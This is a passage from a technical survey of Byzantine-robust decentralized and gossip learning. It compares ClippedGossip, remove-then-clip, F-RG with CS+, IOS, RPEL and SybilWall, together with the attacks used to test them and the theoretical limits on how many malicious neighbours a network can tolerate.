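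In the earlier example, the honest neighbours pull the node at 0 up by 0.2, and the attacker pulls it down by 0.2 by sending −1. The attacker's model is no further from the node than the honest model from clique B, so clipping with a radius of τ = 1 leaves both unchanged and does not stop the attack. It only prevents a stronger attack from pushing the node below 0.

The older zero-sum attack (Peng and Ling, 2020) also blocks training, but by pulling every model towards zero. This usually requires false models that are far from the honest ones and easy to detect. Dissensus attackers send models that stay close to the honest ones when the honest nodes nearly agree, because the attack's pull is proportional to the existing disagreement. They need to know the models of all honest nodes around their target, which the usual threat model allows. They do the most damage next to a link that the rest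 of the network depends on.

He et al. claim that the attack has no effect when all nodes are fully connected, because the false pulls on different nodes add up to zero. The mean is indeed unaffected, but the individual models are not. Suppose three honest peers hold 0, 1 and 2, and one Byzantine peer sends them −3, 1 and 5 respectively. If each honest peer takes a plain average with equal weights of one quarter, all three keep their old values. Their mean is still 1, but they are no closer to agreement. The attack is harmless only with a server, because a server returns the same result to every node.

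### ClippedGossip under attack

The simplest experiment by He and colleagues involves no training. Two honest nodes hold the number 0, two others hold 200, and two Byzantine nodes run a dissensus attack on the honest nodes in the middle. The researchers varied the link weights to get many combinations of δ and γ. ClippedGossip's final error grew almost linearly with δ/γ² and was small when that ratio was below a certain value. Neither δ nor γ alone explained the error nearly as well. The trimmed mean and the median had large errors even with small δ and large γ, partly because they ignore the link weights. A weighted trimmed mean did better, though still worse than ClippedGossip. The clipping radius came from the theoretical formula, which uses information that real nodes would not have.

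A training test on two cliques with 11 honest nodes in total raised the number of dissensus attackers from zero to three while holding γ fixed. Accuracy fell markedly as δ grew. At high δ, the model averaged over all honest nodes performed worse than the models averaged within each clique, so the cliques split under ClippedGossip as they had under the other filters without any attacker.

He and colleagues then turned to networks without such a severe bottleneck, training on MNIST with different data on each node:

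- In the *small-world* network, ten honest nodes start in a ring, and each link has a 15% chance of moving to a random node. Its γ is 0.084.
- In the *torus*, nine honest nodes form a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges join up. Its γ is 0.131.

Two Byzantine nodes, linked to randomly chosen honest nodes, joined each network and used ALIE, inner product manipulation, label flipping and bit flipping. ClippedGossip did best throughout, with the geometric median second. The methods generally did better on the torus, where information spreads faster. A single Byzantine neighbour among five has a weight of about one sixth, hundreds of times the limit in the consensus theorem at γ = 0.131, so the method was much more robust in these tests than its proof guarantees.

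In another test, two dissensus attackers were in the network, but neither was next to the link between two cliques of honest nodes. ClippedGossip brought the cliques to agreement, although this network violates the condition that BRIDGE requires. The trimmed mean and the geometric median discarded the link.

ClippedGossip also worked without an honest majority, in a test where 11 Byzantine nodes joined a ring of five honest ones. One honest node had three Byzantine neighbours and only two honest ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median had sometimes worked with two Byzantine neighbours per node, but both failed when the eleventh attacker joined. All honest nodes had the same kind of data, and the clipping radius was only 0.1, so a node could have learned the task mostly by itself. The test therefore shows that the attackers could not corrupt honest models, but gives little evidence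 on whether honest nodes still received useful information from each other.

These training experiments were each run once by default. ClippedGossip did much worse in the MoNNA tests, where it is called SCC, but the nodes in those tests were fully connected, so there was no bottleneck of the kind it handles well.

### Choosing a radius without knowing who is honest

To compute the clipping radius √(S/δ_i), a node needs the distances to its honest neighbours and the total weight of its Byzantine ones, so it must already know which neighbours are Byzantine. In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) object that this violates the problem's basic assumption. They add that results are very sensitive to the radius and that no theory supports the rule of thumb used in the experiments.

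He and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their adaptive rule needs only an upper limit δ_max on the Byzantine weight. A node sorts its neighbours' models by distance, takes the nearest ones up to a total weight of 1 − δ_max, and sets

τ_i = √(Σ_j W_ij‖x_j − x_i‖²)

over those models. They also tried fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 on two cliques of five honest nodes, each with one attacker, and found similar accuracy for all of them. The adaptive rule did well in every case. This is evidence against great sensitivity, but it covers only three attacks (bit flipping, label flipping and ALIE), none of which targets the radius.

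The rule omits the division by δ_i, so its radius is smaller than the theory requires, and He and colleagues accept somewhat slower convergence as a result. The rule also gives an attacker a new way to interfere. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, illustrates this, assuming that a node counts its own model among the nearest. In the example with five weights of 0.2 and δ_max = 0.2, suppose the Byzantine neighbour sends 0, a copy of the node's own model. The nearest models with a total weight of 0.8 are then the node's own, the two from its clique and the copy. All are at distance zero, so the radius is zero and the node ignores clique B. In real training, the models in a clique would differ slightly, and the pull from clique B would shrink to about the size of those differences.

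Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, make the same criticism of the theoretical radius and propose a rule with a proof. Their remove-then-clip method (RTC) has two stages:

1. The node removes the models furthest from its own, one after another, for as long as the removed weight stays within δ_max. It puts its own model in their place.
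2. It clips the remaining models around its own, with the radius √(S′/δ_max), where S′ is the weighted sum of squared distances to the models that remain.

The node can compute everything in the second formula except an average over random gradients, which it has to replace with the distances it observes. The guarantee for training is again of order δζ²/γ², with δ at most of order γ². The analysis is looser, because the error of one averaging step depends on the most distant honest neighbour instead of a weighted average over all honest neighbours, and ζ² has to bound the heterogeneity at every node.

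Yang and Ghaderi tested RTC on MNIST with 30 nodes, sorting the images by digit before dividing them among the nodes. Each pair of nodes had a link with probability one half. RTC was more accurate than ClippedGossip, UBAR and the geometric median under all three attacks they tested.

| RTC's gain in accuracy over ClippedGossip (%) | Inner product manipulation | ALIE | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|
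| Linear classifier, 5 Byzantine nodes | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Neural network, 5 Byzantine nodes | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Neural network, 10 Byzantine nodes | 26 | 4 | 35 |

The gains are largest with ten attackers, when clipping alone lets each one exert as much influence as the clipping radius allows. But Yang and Ghaderi do not report the radius they used for ClippedGossip, and a badly chosen one could account for part of the difference.

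The networks in these tests were also dense, with about 15 neighbours per node and no bottleneck. On two cliques, the removal stage can cause the original failure again. In the running example, the model from clique B is the furthest away, and its weight of 0.2 is within δ_max, so the node removes it. This happens even if the fourth neighbour is honest, because the node removes models whether or not there is an attack. The theorem does not cover this case, since δ_max is far too large compared with γ². Because of this failure, RTC's advantage in dense networks may not carry over to the sparse ones for which He and colleagues designed ClippedGossip.

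RTC still needs a value for δ_max. Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a low estimate and raising it whenever training fails to converge or accuracy is too low. This may take several attempts, and someone has to be able to tell whether an attack is causing the low accuracy.

Gaucher and colleagues offer two other rules for setting the clipping radius that nodes can compute. One sets a common radius for the whole network, which takes some coordination, and the other lets each node set its own. Their proofs cover only the averaging of fixed values, not training.

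*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach, which uses clipping only until the nodes have found the attackers. The nodes first train for a while with a robust rule such as ClippedGossip. Each node then computes two gradients on separate halves of some data it has set aside and sends both to its neighbours. The neighbours use these gradients to score how suspicious that node is, cut the links to nodes with high scores, and continue with ordinary averaging. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, training then converges without a permanent error and at the same rate as without attackers.

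However, they assume that all honest nodes draw from the same distribution. Then ζ² reflects only differences between random samples, so the permanent error of ClippedGossip is also small. When nodes hold different data, as in the two cliques with different digits, an honest neighbour could look as suspicious as an attacker. The method also tests each neighbour only once. An attacker that behaves honestly until the test would keep its links, and whatever it sent afterwards would be averaged without a filter.

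## How many malicious neighbours a gossip network can tolerate: the F-RG analysis

The guarantee that He and colleagues proved for ClippedGossip holds only when honest nodes give their Byzantine neighbours very little weight, and this condition becomes much stricter as the network gets sparser. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues examine how much of this restriction is unavoidable. They prove an upper limit on the Byzantine weight that a guarantee based on the network's connectivity can allow, and give a practical method that works up to half that limit.

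### Adding up differences instead of averaging models

Suppose three honest nodes form a line, A–B–C, and hold 0, 7 and 0, so their mean is 2.33. If each node repeatedly takes an equal average of its own and its neighbours' models, they eventually agree on 3. B's value gets too much weight because all three nodes use it, while only two use A's and only two use C's. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) shows that unequal weighting also distorts training. Even if the aggregation rule filters out every false message, the nodes minimise a weighted average of the honest losses in which some nodes' data count more than others'.

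The robust gossip method of Gaucher and colleagues, called F-RG, works with differences between models instead. Node i computes

x_i ← x_i − η·F(x_i − x_j, for every neighbour j),

where η is a step size for communication and F is a robust replacement for the weighted sum. If F is the ordinary sum, this is plain gossip averaging. In the example, with link weights of 1 and η = 1/3, A and C each move up by 2.33, B moves down by 4.67, and all three hold the correct mean after one round. Each link pulls its two ends together by equal amounts, so the mean stays where it is.

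In this analysis, a node's weights need not sum to 1. The Byzantine weight b is the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours at any honest node. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours any honest node has. With these unit weights, a safe η depends on the whole network, whereas with Metropolis–Hastings weights, η = 1/2 is always safe and nodes need only local information.

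Gaucher and colleagues had already studied clipped differences in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, using a "dual approach". This treats agreement as one constraint per link, x_i = x_j, and gives each link a variable that records what has flowed along it. When the goal is to average fixed values, gradient descent on these variables is plain gossip. Clipping the flow gives ClippedGossip, and setting the flow to zero removes the link. F-RG also covers other robust sums, and its guarantees extend to training.

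### Robust sums and the constant ρ

Let z_j = x_i − x_j be the difference from neighbour j, and w_j the weight of that link. Gaucher and colleagues call F a (b, ρ)-robust summation if, whenever the Byzantine neighbours have a total weight of at most b,

‖F − Σ w_j z_j‖² ≤ ρ·b·Σ w_j‖z_j‖²,

where both sums run over the honest neighbours only. A smaller ρ means a more accurate rule. If all honest neighbours hold the same model as the node, the right side is zero, so the node must not move, whatever the attackers send. Clipping with a fixed radius fails this test, because attackers can always move the node by their weight times the radius.

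Two practical rules meet the definition:

- *Trimming by distance* drops the largest differences, up to a total weight of b, and adds up the rest. On a complete network it is the nearest-neighbour averaging used in MoNNA. It has ρ = 4.
- *CS+* shortens long differences to a common length τ and adds up everything. With unit weights, τ is the length of the 2b-th largest difference. It has ρ = 2.

Suppose a node at 0 has honest neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which together pull it up by 10, and one Byzantine neighbour, which sends −3.9. Trimming drops the 4, which leaves 1 + 2 + 3 − 3.9 = 2.1, or 7.9 too low. CS+ shortens the 4 to 3.9, the second-largest length, and gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 3.9 − 3.9 = 6, which is 4 too low. In this example, no false value can make CS+ wrong by more than 4, but trimming can be wrong by almost 8 because it drops an honest difference completely and keeps a false one of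 almost the same length.

CS+ clips differences with a total weight of essentially 2b. If all the Byzantine neighbours are among those clipped, the clipped honest neighbours have weight b. If the attackers send shorter differences, the clipped honest neighbours can have weight 2b, which is why ρ is 2. A node that could clip honest neighbours with a weight of exactly b would achieve ρ = 1, but it would need to know which neighbours are honest.

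### Progress in one round

The guarantee for a whole network depends on how strongly its links pull separated models together. Let V be the sum of the honest models' squared distances from their mean. Let D be the sum, over all links between honest nodes, of the link's weight times the squared distance between the models at its two ends. The algebraic connectivity μ₂ is the largest number for which D ≥ μ₂V holds for all possible honest models. It is also the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the honest network's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links.

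On a complete network of h honest nodes with unit weights, D always equals hV, so μ₂ = h. On two cliques of ten honest nodes joined by one link, μ₂ is only about 0.17. If every node in one clique holds 0 and every node in the other holds 1, only the joining link contributes to D, so D = 1 and V = 5, which means μ₂ can be at most D/V = 0.2.

A round of plain gossip lowers V by at least ηD. With a robust sum, the honest nodes' squared errors add up to at most 2ρbD, where the 2 appears because each link affects the nodes at both ends. Gaucher and colleagues show that these errors can undo at most a fraction 2ρb/μ₂ of the guaranteed progress. Their theorem states two results for one round, provided that η is no larger than 1 divided by the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue, μ_max:

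- The honest models' average squared distance from their old mean falls to at most 1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb) times the consensus distance before the round.
- The mean itself moves by a squared distance of at most 2ρbη times that consensus distance.

The honest nodes therefore get closer to their original mean, on average, whenever 2ρb is below μ₂. This limit does not depend on the number of parameters, unlike the limits for methods that must stay inside the convex hull of the honest models.

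The theorem assumes that every message arrives on time. If messages can be late, a node can update as soon as the neighbours it hasn't heard from have a total weight of at most b. This at most doubles ρ, so CS+ would then need 8b to be below μ₂ instead of 4b.

### Bias from repeated rounds

A single round rarely brings nodes close enough together, but each further round gives attackers another chance to move the mean. Let γ = μ₂/μ_max be this paper's definition of the spectral gap, and let s = 2ρb/μ₂ be the Byzantine influence present as a fraction of the maximum allowed. With η = 1/μ_max, each round multiplies the consensus distance by at most 1 − γ(1 − s), and the squared shift of the mean is at most γs times the current consensus distance.

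The table below shows how the bounds change for γ = 0.1 and s = 0.5. Both columns are multiples of the initial spread, where the spread is the square root of the consensus distance.

| Rounds | Largest remaining spread | Largest total shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 8.2 |

After 100 rounds, the nodes almost agree, but the value they agree on could be eight times as far from the honest mean as a typical node was at the start. The shift does not grow forever, because the attackers' influence shrinks as the disagreement does. In general, the square of the shift stays below 4s/(γ(1 − s)²) times the initial consensus distance. These are upper bounds, and a real attack may shift the value much less.

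The same trade-off appears in training, where F-RG uses worker momentum. With one communication round per gradient, the permanent error is at most of order ζ²/(γ²(1 − s)²). This bound must be loose when there are few attackers, because it stays positive even with none, while the permanent error in the ClippedGossip bound falls to zero. With roughly 1/(γ(1 − s)) rounds per gradient, up to a logarithmic factor, the bound improves to order sζ²/(γ(1 − s)²), which is zero without attackers and grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ². However, every node must send its full model to all its neighbours again in each extra round.

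### The limit set by connectivity

Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no algorithm has a guarantee that depends only on μ₂ and b when 2b ≥ μ₂. For any such values, they construct a network on which the algorithm fails to bring honest nodes closer to their mean.

The construction has three cliques of m nodes, and each node also has links to k nodes in each of the other two cliques. All the nodes in one clique are Byzantine, but the honest nodes do not know which clique it is. The argument is then the same as for three peers, with a clique in place of each peer. One honest clique holds 0 and the other holds 1, and the Byzantine clique reports 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Neither honest clique can rule out that the clique agreeing with it is honest. If it were, their shared value would already be the honest mean, and they would have to keep it. Both honest cliques therefore keep their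 values and never agree.

Every honest node in this network has k Byzantine neighbours, and μ₂ is 2k, so 2b equals μ₂. No algorithm can guarantee progress here, even with a large honest majority. With m = 1,000 and k = 1, for example, each honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour. The proof assumes that honest nodes cannot use digital signatures to expose conflicting messages.

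On a complete network with h honest nodes, f Byzantine nodes and unit weights, μ₂ = h and b = f. The general limit, 2b < μ₂, then becomes 2f < h, so fewer than one third of all nodes may be Byzantine, the same limit as in averaging agreement. CS+ needs 4f < h, and trimming by distance needs 8f < h.

| | ρ | Condition | Byzantine fraction on a complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 1 | 2b < μ₂ | below 1/3 |
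| CS+ | 2 | 4b < μ₂ | below 1/5 |
| Trimming by distance | 4 | 8b < μ₂ | below 1/9 |

This proof guarantees trimming only up to the one-ninth figure, but trimming is not known to fail at that point. MoNNA's analysis shows that repeated trimming can still bring honest peers closer to agreement when almost one fifth of all peers are Byzantine.

Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can achieve ρ = 1 and so close the gap between one fifth and one third. A node could do so if its Byzantine neighbours had a total weight of exactly b and it knew a group of neighbours, with total weight 2b, that included all of them. Nodes in the three-clique network have this information because they know that the attackers are outside their own clique, but nodes in general do not. As of October 2026, no published rule appears to solve the general problem. Later work by Gaucher and Dieuleveut,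 *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), aims instead to reduce the communication that Byzantine-resilient optimisation needs.

### ClippedGossip and IOS by the same measure

The analysis improves the known guarantee for ClippedGossip. With its theoretical clipping radius, ClippedGossip is a version of F-RG with ρ = 4, so it works as long as 8b is below μ₂. When every node has the same number of neighbours, the original condition from He and colleagues becomes roughly c·b ≤ γμ₂, with a large constant c. The additional factor γ makes the condition much stricter on sparse networks, about 10 times as strict on a ring of ten nodes and about 1,000 times as strict on a ring of 100.

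The improved guarantee still uses the radius that a node can compute only if it knows which neighbours are honest. This radius minimises the error bound in the proof, so any practical substitute has a weaker bound.

Iterative outlier scissor (IOS), proposed by Wu and colleagues, uses only information available to the nodes. A node computes the weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, discards the neighbour's model furthest from that average, and recomputes the average. It repeats this until it has discarded q models, its estimate of the number of Byzantine neighbours. In the earlier BRIDGE example, a node at 5.0 receives 4.9, 5.1, 5.2 and −100. The average is −15.96, so IOS discards −100 and returns 5.05. BRIDGE also discarded 5.2, because it trims equally at both ends.

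IOS uses symmetric link weights to avoid counting some nodes' data more than others'. On a network whose nodes have different numbers of neighbours, this gave 90.2% accuracy without an attack, compared with 89.3% for a similar filter that weights all of a node's neighbours equally.

The guarantee for IOS gets weaker as the network grows. Gaucher and colleagues summarise its condition as 8b√h ≤ μ₂, where h is the number of honest nodes. On a complete network with 100 honest nodes, this permits one Byzantine node, whereas CS+ permits 24. The √h probably arises because Wu and colleagues measure a rule's error against the most distant honest model, whose squared distance from the mean can be up to h times the average. Wu and colleagues' full condition also contains a factor of 12 that the summary omits. With that factor included, a complete network needs more than 9,000 honest nodes before the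 theorem covers even one Byzantine node.

IOS did far better than this in experiments. In random networks with 20 honest nodes, where each pair was linked with probability 0.7, it worked well with up to six Byzantine nodes. Wu and colleagues also compared it with other rules on a network of two well-connected groups, with ten honest and two Byzantine nodes. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST, with images of only one digit at each honest node. The isolation attack in this test is a dissensus attack strong enough to cancel the honest neighbours' influence under plain averaging. In the copying attack, Byzantine nodes resend randomly chosen honest models.

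| Test accuracy (%) | No attack | Sign flipping | Isolation | Copying | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gossip | 91.73 | 48.99 | 10.00 | 91.66 | 91.11 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 77.60 | 74.55 | 33.39 | 81.03 | 82.03 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.72 | 72.02 | 58.53 | 87.21 | 77.85 |
| ClippedGossip | 91.73 | 48.99 | 86.12 | 91.65 | 91.11 |
| IOS | 91.73 | 91.66 | 91.64 | 88.84 | 82.78 |

IOS was the only one of these rules to withstand both sign flipping and isolation, but it lost nine points under ALIE, while ClippedGossip and even plain gossip lost less than one. ClippedGossip used a fixed radius of 0.3, so a better radius might have helped it against sign flipping.

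The median has low accuracy without an attack because it can leave a node at its own value even when some neighbours have different values. On the denser six-node network from the BRIDGE example, node 1 has the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, including its own. Trimming moved it to 1/3, but the median is 0, so the node never moves.

### One Byzantine neighbour on a ring

The limit is strict for sparse networks. On a ring of ten honest nodes with unit weights, μ₂ is 2 − 2cos 36°, or about 0.38. If one honest node has one Byzantine neighbour, b is 1, so 2b is more than five times μ₂. No guarantee based on μ₂ and b can then apply. Giving all links the same smaller weight does not help, because μ₂ and b shrink by the same factor.

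Adding links increases the network's tolerance of malicious neighbours, but slowly. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses ten honest nodes in a circle, each linked to its nearest neighbours on both sides.

| Honest neighbours per node | μ₂ | Byzantine neighbours allowed in principle | With CS+ | With trimming by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
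| 6 | 4.38 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 (complete) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With CS+, each of the ten nodes needs links to six of the other nine for the guarantee to cover one Byzantine neighbour. At that density, gossip uses only a third less traffic than a complete network.

Some algorithms may still work on the ring despite these figures, because the theorem only shows that, for any μ₂ and b with 2b ≥ μ₂, there is a network, the three-clique one, on which the algorithm fails. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on other properties of the network might allow more Byzantine neighbours.

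For example, suppose one Byzantine node has a link to each of the ten honest nodes on the ring, and every node knows the layout. Two honest nodes that are not neighbours can reach each other by three separate paths: clockwise, anticlockwise and through the Byzantine node. If each node sends its model along all three, the recipient can accept the version that arrives at least twice, which must be correct. All honest nodes then know each other's models, as they would on a complete network with one Byzantine node among eleven, where CS+ has a guarantee. This shows that resilient training can be possible on a network with b = 1 and μ₂ = 0.38, although this method requires much more communication than gossip and would not work if the nodes knew only their own neighbours.

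Gossip can also succeed beyond the limit in practice. When He and colleagues placed two dissensus attackers away from the only link between two cliques, ClippedGossip still brought the cliques to agreement. The limit does not account for this placement because b measures only the attackers' weight at the most exposed honest node.

### Pushing a network apart along its weakest cut

The dissensus attack pushes each node away from its honest neighbours in the current round. Gaucher and colleagues consider this short-sighted, because honest nodes normally communicate for many rounds. Small disagreements within a well-connected group disappear quickly whatever the attackers do, while disagreement lasts longest between parts of the network with few links between them. Their **Spectral Heterogeneity attack** targets this longer-lasting disagreement.

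The attackers first compute the Fiedler vector e, the eigenvector of the honest network's Laplacian that belongs to μ₂. It assigns a number to each honest node, and nodes that are far apart in the network get very different numbers. The signs typically divide the network into two weakly connected parts. The attackers then measure how far the current models already differ along this division, Σ_j e_j x_j, and push each node i in the direction

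e_i·(Σ_j e_j x_j),

which increases the existing difference. Nodes with positive entries move one way and nodes with negative entries the other.

Suppose two cliques are joined by one link, with every node in one holding −0.5 and every node in the other holding 0.5. A node without a link to the other clique already agrees with all its honest neighbours, so a dissensus attack does not move it. The Spectral Heterogeneity attack pushes this node outwards, and does so harder than it pushes the node with the link. The attackers must know the whole honest network and all its models, which is more than dissensus requires, but the usual threat model allows it.

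Gaucher and colleagues tested the attack on a network with the same structure as the honest network in their impossibility proof. It has two cliques of 13 honest nodes, with each node also linked to eight nodes in the other clique, so μ₂ = 16. No guarantee based on μ₂ can cover eight or more Byzantine neighbours per node, and the guarantees for CS+ and trimming by distance stop at three and one, respectively. They varied the number of Byzantine neighbours from 1 to 11 and searched for the attack strength that caused the largest error for each honest node and each defence. This search matters especially for trimming, because nodes discard false models that are too extreme, so an attack that is too strong makes the defence look better than it is.

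On MNIST, with somewhat different data on each node, the Spectral Heterogeneity attack disrupted ClippedGossip, IOS and distance-based trimming more than the dissensus or ALIE attacks did. CS+ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that the theory correctly ranks the methods by how many attackers they tolerate, and that trimming fails before the theoretical limit.

Each training setting was run only once, although the tests that only averaged fixed values used six random seeds. The network was also dense, with every honest node linked to 20 of the other 25. On CIFAR-10, with 16 honest nodes and μ₂ = 12, the attacks that push nodes apart sometimes raised the training loss without reducing test accuracy. The paper gives the number of Byzantine neighbours in that test as one in the text and three in the table of settings. The guarantee for CS+ covers one or two but not three,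 so whether it applies to that test depends on which number is correct.

The comparison may also be unfair to ClippedGossip. The experiments use an adaptive clipping radius that is divided by the Byzantine weight, a step that the practical rule from He and colleagues omits. For a node with 20 honest and 4 Byzantine neighbours, this makes the radius 2.5 times as large, so each attacker can push the node's model 2.5 times as far.

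## Random neighbours, fake identities and exposure to neighbours

On a fixed network, an attacker next to an important link keeps that position for the whole run. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* removes this advantage with robust pull-based epidemic learning (RPEL), in which every node chooses new neighbours at random in every round. The guarantee then depends on the number of Byzantine nodes in a random sample rather than the shape of the network.

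### Asking for models instead of accepting them

In each round of RPEL, a node updates its momentum and takes a local step. It then picks s other nodes at random, requests their models, and combines the models it receives with its own using a robust rule. The experiments use nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each model with the average of the models closest to it, followed by the trimmed mean.

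In an earlier form of epidemic learning, by De Vos and colleagues, each node pushed its model to random recipients instead of pulling models from random nodes. A Byzantine node can ignore the limit on recipients and push to every node. Suppose 10 of 100 nodes are Byzantine and s = 15. With pushing, an honest node receives about 13.5 honest models per round on average, and up to ten Byzantine ones. With pulling, it receives 15 models, of which about 1.5 are Byzantine on average, and an attacker cannot make honest nodes pull from it more often.

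Pulling lets attackers stall a node by answering late. RPEL assumes that honest nodes always answer promptly, so attackers have to do the same. Handling slow honest nodes remains an open problem.

### How many peers to ask

A node loses its honest majority when at least half of the models it combines, including its own, are Byzantine. With s = 15, this takes eight Byzantine models. The chance of drawing exactly k of the ten attackers is

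C(10, k) · C(89, 15 − k) / C(99, 15),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the results for k = 8, 9 and 10 gives about 1.5 in a million. But 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws in 200 rounds, so the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is about 2.6%.

The same calculation for other sample sizes shows how quickly the risk falls:

| Peers asked | Byzantine models that end the honest majority | Chance in one draw | Expected number in 200 rounds |
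|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 6 | 1 in 146 | 123 |
| 9 | 5 of 10 | 1 in 2,700 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 8 of 16 | 1 in 680,000 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 10 of 20 | 1 in 170 million | 0.0001 |

A bad draw need not ruin training, because the node draws again in the next round, but the proof covers only runs without one.

With s = 15, the 100 nodes exchange 1,500 models per round, compared with 9,900 if every node sends to every other. The saving grows with the network because the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. In the paper's five simulated runs with 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, sampling 30 peers preserved an honest majority at every honest node for 200 rounds. The formula gives about a 6% chance that at least one node loses its honest majority in such a run. The paper's general lemma is much more conservative. For 99% confidence, it requires 683 peers in the network of 100,000 nodes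 and 476 in the network of 100, where each node has only 99 peers.

The convergence theorem also requires more than an honest majority. As in the server's lower bound, a node cannot distinguish f unusual honest models from f Byzantine ones. If f of the m models it combines are 1 and the rest are 0, a robust rule must output 0. If the models equal to 1 are honest, the squared error is then f/(m − 2f) times the variance of the honest models. The theorem requires this ratio to be below one sixth, so fewer than one eighth of the models may be Byzantine. The main experiments allowed for 7 Byzantine models out of 16, 6 out of 16 and 3 out of 7, so the theorem covers none of them, whatever the aggregation rule.

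### RPEL's experiments

The researchers trained small convolutional networks under three attacks: sign flipping, inner product manipulation and ALIE. Before choosing which models to send to a node, the attackers saw the honest models it had received. On CIFAR-10, with 20 nodes, 3 of them Byzantine, accuracy was close to 75% when each node asked six peers, about the same as when it asked all 19. On MNIST, where each node asked 15 peers, RPEL reached high accuracy with 10 Byzantine nodes among 100 and with 6 among 30.

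These runs provide little evidence about what happens after a bad draw. Attackers could not outvote honest models in the tests where three attackers faced four honest models or six faced ten. Only the 100-node test allowed a bad draw, with a 2.6% chance per run, and the researchers ran it with two random seeds.

On MNIST, RPEL was also more robust than CS+, ClippedGossip and distance-based trimming, which ran on random fixed networks that carried the same number of models. The gap was largest when nodes had few neighbours, and RPEL's worst honest node consistently did better than theirs. On a fixed network, a node with many Byzantine neighbours has them in every round, whereas RPEL draws new neighbours at random each round. However, some of the fixed networks may not have met the connectivity conditions those methods need. RPEL also requires every node to be able to contact every other, and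 the fixed-network methods are meant for cases where that is impossible.

### When attackers control the list of peers

RPEL assumes that a node can choose uniformly from all participants. In a large open network, nodes may know only a few addresses and learn others from their peers, a process called peer sampling. Byzantine nodes can reply with only each other's addresses. If this raises the chance that a sampled peer is Byzantine from 10% to 30%, a node that samples 15 peers loses its honest majority in one sample out of 20, instead of one in 680,000. In an eclipse attack, all of a node's neighbours are hostile, so it learns nothing from honest nodes.

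Several protocols aim to keep peer sampling random despite Byzantine nodes, including Brahms (2008), SecureCyclon (2023) and LIFT (2026). GRANITE (2025) addresses gossip learning with changing neighbours. RPEL's guarantee would hold with such a protocol only if the proportion of Byzantine nodes among sampled peers stayed close to their proportion in the whole network.

### Many identities for one attacker

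Uniform sampling does not help if one attacker can join many times. If an attacker adds ten false identities to the 100-node example, 20 of the 110 nodes are Byzantine, and the expected number of bad draws in a run rises from 0.03 to about 17. BTARD counters this by requiring newcomers to prove they have done computing work. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, instead let anyone join, then try to recognise false identities by their models.

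The SybilWall method builds on FoolsGold, a server method that assumes Sybils send unusually similar updates because they share a goal. A SybilWall node adds up all the models each neighbour has sent and compares the directions of these sums. It gives little weight to neighbours whose sums closely match another node's, and full weight to its own model. Krum instead favours similarity by selecting the model with the smallest total distance to the models nearest it, so it can select a model from a group of nearly identical Sybils.

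An attacker could avoid the comparison by linking only one Sybil to each honest node. SybilWall nodes therefore also pass on signed sums from other nodes, mostly nearby ones. Recipients use these sums for comparison but do not average them into their models.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest nodes that held very different mixtures of image classes. The Sybils either swapped the labels of two classes or planted a backdoor. On Fashion-MNIST, with an average of four Sybil links per honest node, both attacks defeated most of the other rules, but FoolsGold and SybilWall resisted them. With one link per node, SybilWall had the highest accuracy under label flipping, but the backdoor's success rate rose slowly throughout training.

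On MNIST, adding Sybils made the attacks less successful, because each node had more copies to compare. SybilWall therefore removes the benefit of false identities, but it does not stop a single attacker with one identity. Combining SybilWall with the median made the attacks less successful but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

The defence depends on the Sybils' models being similar. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each identity, but they acknowledge that the attacker could disguise the copies by adding random noise to unimportant weights. They also assume that every node has at least one honest neighbour, which excludes eclipse attacks.

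SybilWall would be hard to combine with RPEL. Werthenbach and Pouwelse argue against pulling because some nodes are offline or unreachable, and because answering requests would let attackers make their Sybils look more diverse. SybilWall also computes a neighbour's current model from two successive sums, but an RPEL node that asks 15 of 99 peers has only a 15% chance of asking a given peer again in the next round.

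### Attacks on message relay

BTARD has a different weakness, because its hashes, inner products and accusations must reach every honest peer by gossip broadcast. In *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains*, Li, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers that stop gossip messages from spreading. These attackers corrupt the best-connected nodes, and adaptive attackers can release some nodes and corrupt others while a message is travelling.

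In a random network of 1,000 nodes with an average of eight links each, 30% of the nodes were corrupted. The honest nodes that received a given message made up 68.15% of the network on average, out of a possible 70%. That is enough for blockchains that need two thirds of the nodes to agree, but BTARD needs every honest peer to have the same information. About 18 honest nodes missed each message on average, and if the message were an accusation, they would keep a member that the others had banned. Raising the average to about 15 links removed most of the losses in networks of up to 5,000 nodes.

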